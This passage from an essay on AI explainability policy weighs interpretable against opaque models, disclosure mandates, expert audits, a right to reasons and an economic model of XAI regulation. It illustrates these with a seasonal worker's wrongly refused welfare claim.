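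Invented figures show when this works. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease correctly 80% of the time on their own. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but doctors use it in only 40% of cases. An interpretable one is right 90% of the time, and they use it in 80% of cases. If doctors follow whichever system they use, overall accuracy is

- opaque: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 80 = 86%
- interpretable: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88%.

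In general, the less accurate system does more good if its use rate multiplied by its advantage over unaided doctors exceeds the same product for the opaque system. Here it does, with 8 points (0.8 × 10) against 6 for the opaque system (0.4 × 15).

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view. He argues that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it, and notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients outweighs the loss of accuracy. The citizens' juries took a similar position in the stroke and kidney cases.

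Hatherley and colleagues reply that the preference may be justified, because an accurate output helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it well. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine. One said "it doesn't have to be very accurate". For that purpose, knowing why the system picked an area may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

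They also don't think developers can avoid the choice by adding explanations to an opaque system afterwards. These explanations only approximate what the model does and are often incomplete. If a system marks the parts of a breast scan that led it to classify a patient as high-risk, a physician who disagrees still has little reason to change her mind.

The argument from adoption is sound at the example's adoption rates, but those rates can change. Doctors who see an opaque system perform well in a trial may start using it, and it would overtake the interpretable one if its use rate rose above about 53%. The calculation also assumes that doctors use both systems equally well, but in the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's formula corrected fewer of its serious errors. A hospital would therefore need to compare patients' results under both systems before choosing.

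The argument also depends on clinicians' power to refuse a system. Developers have to take clinicians' preferences seriously because a hospital may not buy a system that its doctors won't use. The Vienna applicant has no such power, because the bank will use its scoring model to assess her whether or not she understands it.

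## Whether mandates should rest on public demand

An applicant who can't refuse a bank's scoring model depends on lawmakers to make the bank explain it. In a democracy, the obvious reason to impose that duty is that people want it. But people who endorse disclosure in surveys often ignore it or give it up for something else, so opponents can also use evidence about what people want to argue that the law should leave companies alone.

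### The argument against mandates

Written out as premises, the opponents' argument is:

1. Policy should track what people value.
2. People value disclosure little.
3. Disclosure has costs.
4. Therefore the law should not require disclosure.

The conclusion does not follow yet, because something of little value can still be worth more than it costs. A company can add "I am an AI system" to its chatbot's greeting for almost nothing. Explanations cost more, and the earlier loan example helps with the comparison. There, *b* was the reader's expected gain, *c* the cost of her time and *s* the gain to everyone else. Now let *u* be the share of people who use the explanation, and *k* the cost of preparing one for each person entitled to it. A mandate does more good than harm if

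u × (b − c + s) > k.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an explanation costs €2 to prepare for each person entitled to one, and 3% of them use it. If each user gains €150 on average and spends €30 worth of time, the benefit is 0.03 × €120, or €3.60 per person entitled. The mandate is then worthwhile even though 97% of people ignore the explanation. If users gain only €50 each, the benefit falls to €0.60, and the mandate is not worthwhile unless each use also benefits other people by more than about €47.

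When people undervalue something, "what people value" can mean more than one thing. If they undervalue disclosure by their own standards, their survey answers support a mandate but their choices don't, and lawmakers can't choose between them by appealing to public demand. If people pass up information that would improve their decisions, their choices are a poor guide even to their own goals. In Chan's experiment, for example, the average bid for an explanation fell when the explanation became more useful. And if disclosure mainly benefits others, individual choices leave out most of that benefit. For example, a diner who never reads restaurant hygiene reports may still vote to keep the inspectors.

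The claim that people value disclosure little is too general. Germans in König and colleagues' experiments gave up several points of cancer detection for a more transparent algorithm, and people who learned what a chatbot was trying to do became much harder to persuade. Polish borrowers rarely asked for explanations, but the banks' replies were of little use. Under the rival hypothesis, such low demand is a reason to improve or drop a particular disclosure. It is not evidence of the disclosure's value to society. Low demand can even strengthen the case for a law, because companies already have a reason to provide information that customers would switch suppliers to get.

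Disclosure has drawbacks, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against it relies heavily on them. Writers who admit using AI lose trust, fluent explanations can lead people to accept bad advice, and trivial notices crowd out important ones. These drawbacks vary too much between designs to support a general conclusion about disclosure. If an explanation misleads its readers, *b* is negative and requiring it does harm. That is a reason to reject that explanation, but it doesn't count against a one-line notice or a filing with a regulator.

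### What the public can decide

Public demand has the strongest democratic justification as a basis for mandates, because people live under the rules, pay for them through prices and taxes, and usually know their own interests better than officials do. But it is hard to establish what people demand when their poll answers and their choices disagree. Poll answers can also reflect misunderstanding. For example, 80% of Americans support labeling food that contains DNA, though almost all food does.

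In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives a reason to trust informed opinions more than quick ones. Before American agencies ask for comments on a proposed rule, they publish the need for it, their authority to make it and the reasons behind it. She asks readers to imagine that in 2017 the communications regulator had skipped this step and asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally. Many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider, so their answers would not have reflected their preferences. Someone who has a few seconds to rate "explainable AI" in a survey is in much the same position.

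This supports using informed deliberation to guide policy where snap preferences can't. The British citizens' juries, for example, had time to work out in which cases a person could use an explanation. Each jury is small, and whoever picks its witnesses can influence its conclusions, so a government could hold several juries with different witnesses and rely on conclusions that most of the juries reach.

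Juries are better suited to questions of value than to questions of fact. They can decide whether wrongly refusing someone a benefit is worse than wrongly paying one, but finding out whether a notice helps people challenge a refusal takes an experiment rather than discussion.

### What experts can decide

König and colleagues want accountability rules "regardless of what citizens think". They suggest that experts carry out audits or impact assessments, because most people can't properly assess an algorithm's design. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, similarly want regulators and civil-society groups to review whole systems for accuracy and bias. For example, an auditor who compares a thousand refusals might find that most went to people from one district, even if each applicant found their own refusal plausible. If the auditor can get the fault corrected, everyone benefits,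 including people who never read a disclosure or explanation.

The main danger is capture, in which an industry's supervisors come to serve it. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes how this happened with privacy seals, which certify that a company protects personal data. The certifiers depend on members' fees and fear losing members to less demanding schemes, so they are reluctant to punish them. TrustE, one of the largest, had a long history of overlooking major breaches. American companies could receive Europeans' personal data by joining such a scheme until the EU's Court of Justice ended the arrangement in 2015. METR similarly depends on Anthropic for access. A regulator could reduce such dependence by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the whole industry.

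Critics may also call it paternalistic to let experts decide what companies disclose. The objection is weak against confidential filings, which don't stop anyone from reading or choosing what they like. It is stronger when experts withhold a fact because they think the public would misread it, as in Sunstein's argument against GM labels.

Experts have no special authority over the value judgements in an audit, such as how many honest claimants a fraud detector may wrongly flag. An elected legislature can set that limit and leave experts to measure whether an agency stays within it. The public may favour this division of labour, since most of McFadden and Lusk's respondents wanted experts to decide about GM labels.

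### A right to reasons

A right doesn't depend on how many people use it. Defendants are entitled to know the charges against them even if most never read the charge sheet. Vredenburgh begins her argument with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him what he is accused of.

She holds that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes only tolerable burdens. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. It matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as a welfare agency or the credit system in a country where people need loans to get ahead.

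Vredenburgh argues that evidence of a problem isn't enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in the United States, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so they may not see that a test result is grounds for complaint. Vredenburgh thinks they need to know why the employer considered the test relevant to the job.

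Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, make the related criticism that current explanation methods concentrate on describing how a system works. Behm would learn from such a description that his score lowered his ranking. To justify the ranking, the employer would have to show that the score predicts how well someone stacks shelves, and it might not be able to.

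Edwards and Veale doubt that a right to explanation is a good remedy, for several reasons:

- It puts the burden on individuals. Europeans have long been able to ask companies for their personal data, but this takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use it effectively.
- An explanation may not reveal the fault. Researchers struggle to find some biases even with the full dataset, and a bias may show only across many users.
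- It often comes too late. By the time an applicant learns why an agency turned her down, she may have lost what she applied for.

Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that is hard to use creates the illusion that lawmakers have solved the problem. They compare it to consent to privacy policies, which once protected people but now mostly protects companies. They would put more effort into checking systems before release and letting organisations bring complaints on behalf of groups of people.

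Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates to ease the burden on individuals. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. A caseworker who sees hundreds of such letters can also spot a pattern that no single claimant would notice.

This makes the right much more useful, but it also changes what the right requires. A claimant may never read an explanation, because an adviser reads it and appeals for her. The state would then meet its duty through something close to institutional disclosure, and the quality of the remedy would depend on how well the state funded the advisers. The claimant still needs to hear some of the reasons herself, because if her adviser wins the appeal without telling her what went wrong, she can't avoid the same problem next year.

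Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because it is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. An agency could investigate how rare these cases are by having experts recheck a random sample of refusals, then counting the errors that the experts missed and that claimants found once they saw the reasons.

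MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that people must widely be able to know how others govern them, and to challenge it if necessary. On this view, a state that governs by a secret formula wrongs its citizens even if every result is correct. But the state could meet much of this demand by publishing its rules, without writing to each person.

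### When full explanations leave customers worse off

Vredenburgh's right applies only if its burden is tolerable, and a duty to explain can impose burdens beyond paperwork. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which customers like explanations and companies can produce them for free. In this model, a law that requires full explanations can still leave customers worse off.

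The model has three kinds of player:

- A policymaker chooses the level of explanation, ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The aim is to maximise the sum of company profits and customers' benefits.
- Two companies sell a product based on AI, such as loans. Each chooses its quality and then its price. If explanations are optional, each company first decides whether to offer them at the policymaker's level or not at all.
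- Customers choose whichever company suits them better. They differ in how much they care about quality and in which kind of explanation they need.

Apart from a constant, a customer's benefit from buying is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d,

where *q* is the product's quality, *p* its price and θ how much she cares about quality. The distance *d* measures how badly the company's way of explaining fits her needs, and *t* measures how much a bad fit bothers customers. One lender might explain why it refused an applicant, for instance, while the other explains what she would have to change. An applicant who wants the second kind of explanation will pay somewhat more to borrow from the second lender.

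As ξ rises, both companies' explanations come to satisfy everybody, and this reason to prefer one company disappears. They then have to compete harder on price. When the two ways of explaining are as different as possible and both companies offer the same quality, the model's formulas give a price of t(1 − ξ) and a profit for each company of

t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β),

where β reflects how expensive quality is. The second term is what each company spends on quality. With invented values of €100 for *t* and 0.01 for β, the results are:

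| Level of explanation | Price | Each company's profit, per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | €49.31 |
| 0.5 | €50 | €24.31 |
| 0.9 | €10 | €4.31 |
| 1 | €0 | −€0.69 |

The model leaves out the cost of serving each customer, so a price of zero means the company makes no margin. Customers benefit from each increase in explanation as long as the companies stay in business. At full explanation, both companies lose money and leave the market, so customers get nothing.

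The harm therefore begins only close to a full explanation. With these values, the companies still break even at a level of 0.986. More generally, the formulas imply that when companies explain in different ways, the best mandatory level never falls below about 97% of a full explanation. If both companies explain in the same way, the limit can be much lower, and with these values it is 44%. Above that limit the model has no stable outcome, because the companies would undercut each other on price while also cutting quality, so it doesn't show whether customers would lose.

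The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the companies differ only in quality, price and explanations, every customer buys from one of them, and no new company replaces one that leaves. Real banks also differ in their branches, brands and lending rules, so explaining everything would not reduce their margins to zero. The model also assumes that explanations don't reduce accuracy. Most importantly, its customers enjoy explanations but never use one to correct a mistake, so the model leaves out the main benefits a mandate is supposed to bring.

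Even without those benefits, Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandatory explanations generally make society better off than optional ones. Where customers care little about explanations, a mandate adds nothing because both companies offer them voluntarily. The model therefore gives a reason not to require complete explanations, but little support for the view that the law should require none.

The version published in 2025, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, assumes a policymaker who considers only consumers. It concludes that flexible rules work better than either full transparency or no regulation. Davis gives an example from insurance in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*. Customers may prefer one or both insurers to explain less, because this can encourage the insurers to offer better products.

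### A benefits refusal under five designs

A state welfare agency has no competitor, so a price war can't drive it out of business. Suppose a hotel worker earns €3,000 a month from April to September and nothing in winter. The state pays a supplement to anyone who earns less than €1,200 in a month. The agency's automated system divides her annual income of €18,000 by 12, counts €1,500 as her January income and refuses her claim.

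The error is realistic. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that spread people's annual income evenly across the year and sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct their debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

Lawmakers could respond with any of five designs, each of which needs different evidence:

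| Design | Main basis | Evidence to collect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short identity disclosure | Public demand, at very low cost | How many people mistake the system for a human | Nearly everyone already knows |
| Intent disclosure for persuasive systems | Public demand, since people use it | Effects in real conversations, and operators' reactions | Operators make their systems push harder |
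| Explanation on request, tied to an appeal | A right to reasons | Wrong decisions reversed | More people accept wrong decisions |
| Detailed filings to a body that can act | Expert need | Faults found and corrected | Serious faults go unnoticed |
| AI label, after a trial and with a review date | Public demand, if the trial confirms a benefit | Changes in understanding and behaviour | No benefit by the review date |

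If the hotel worker phones the agency and an AI voice agent answers, an identity disclosure tells her she is talking to software. The disclosure does not help her with the refusal, so one sentence is enough, preferably with a way to reach a human. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised a text chatbot without a label, so lawmakers most need evidence about phone calls.

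If the agency had told the voice agent to talk callers out of appealing, the hotel worker would want to know, but a legislature should ban such an instruction rather than require its disclosure. Disclosing intent makes more sense for persuasion that the law allows, such as selling insurance or campaigning for a policy. Before requiring it, lawmakers would need evidence of how real operators react, and auditors who can see the actual instructions.

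The hotel worker would gain most directly from an explanation. France's Digital Republic Act, which Edwards and Veale describe, gives people a right to one when the administration uses an algorithm in a decision about them, even if a human also took part. The administration must tell them how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and what operations it carried out. It must also give the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights in the person's own case. The hotel worker would see the €1,500 for January and know at once that it was wrong. The British data protection regulator calls an account of which data went into a decision, and how, a "data explanation" in ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*

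An opaque model would make this harder. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* warns that explanations added to such a model afterwards are not a reliable basis for overturning an unfair decision. The agency's averaging rule, by contrast, is simple enough to state exactly. For decisions about basic entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out systems so opaque that people have no chance to understand how to comply with the rules.

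Vredenburgh also points out that people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether to appeal. The letter should therefore include an appeal form, the deadline for appealing and the phone number of a free adviser. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar suggests asking whether patients can use an explanation instead of whether they received one. That standard would also suit welfare letters.

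The agency could test this by randomly sending refused claimants either the old letter or the new one. If 5% of people win an appeal after the old letter, a trial with about 2,200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. Independent reviewers should also recheck some refusals that claimants didn't appeal, in case the clearer letter persuades people to accept wrong ones.

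Individual appeals would still leave most wrong refusals uncorrected. Suppose the averaging rule has led to 2,000 wrong refusals, 5% of those claimants ask for an explanation, and 80% of those who ask win an appeal. The agency then corrects 80 cases. If the law also makes the agency reopen every case with the same fault, those appeals could help all 2,000 people. The agency would then have a reason to settle the first appeals quietly, so the appeals body should publish any fault it finds.

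A detailed filing could prevent the error. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before they start, and to consult the regulator if they can't reduce the risk enough. A reviewer who asked how the system handled irregular incomes could spot the averaging rule before anyone lost a payment. But someone has to ask, and Edwards and Veale note that data protection authorities lack money and technical staff.

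Outside groups could supply some of the missing expertise. Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets member states allow organisations to bring complaints without a request from an affected person. A welfare-rights group could then challenge the averaging rule on behalf of all seasonal workers, but it would need access to the system and its data. Edwards and Veale suggest secure facilities like those where statistics offices let researchers analyse sensitive records. To test this scrutiny, a government could plant known faults in test filings and count how many the reviewers find.

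A label reading "AI-assisted decision" at the top of the refusal letter would be the measure least certain to help. It might prompt the hotel worker to question the result or convince her that no human could change it. The agency should therefore test the label on a random sample of letters before the legislature requires it everywhere, and count both successful appeals and valid claims that people abandon. Since people may get used to the label, the law could then set a review after three years and let the requirement lapse unless a new trial shows that the label still helps people correct wrong refusals.
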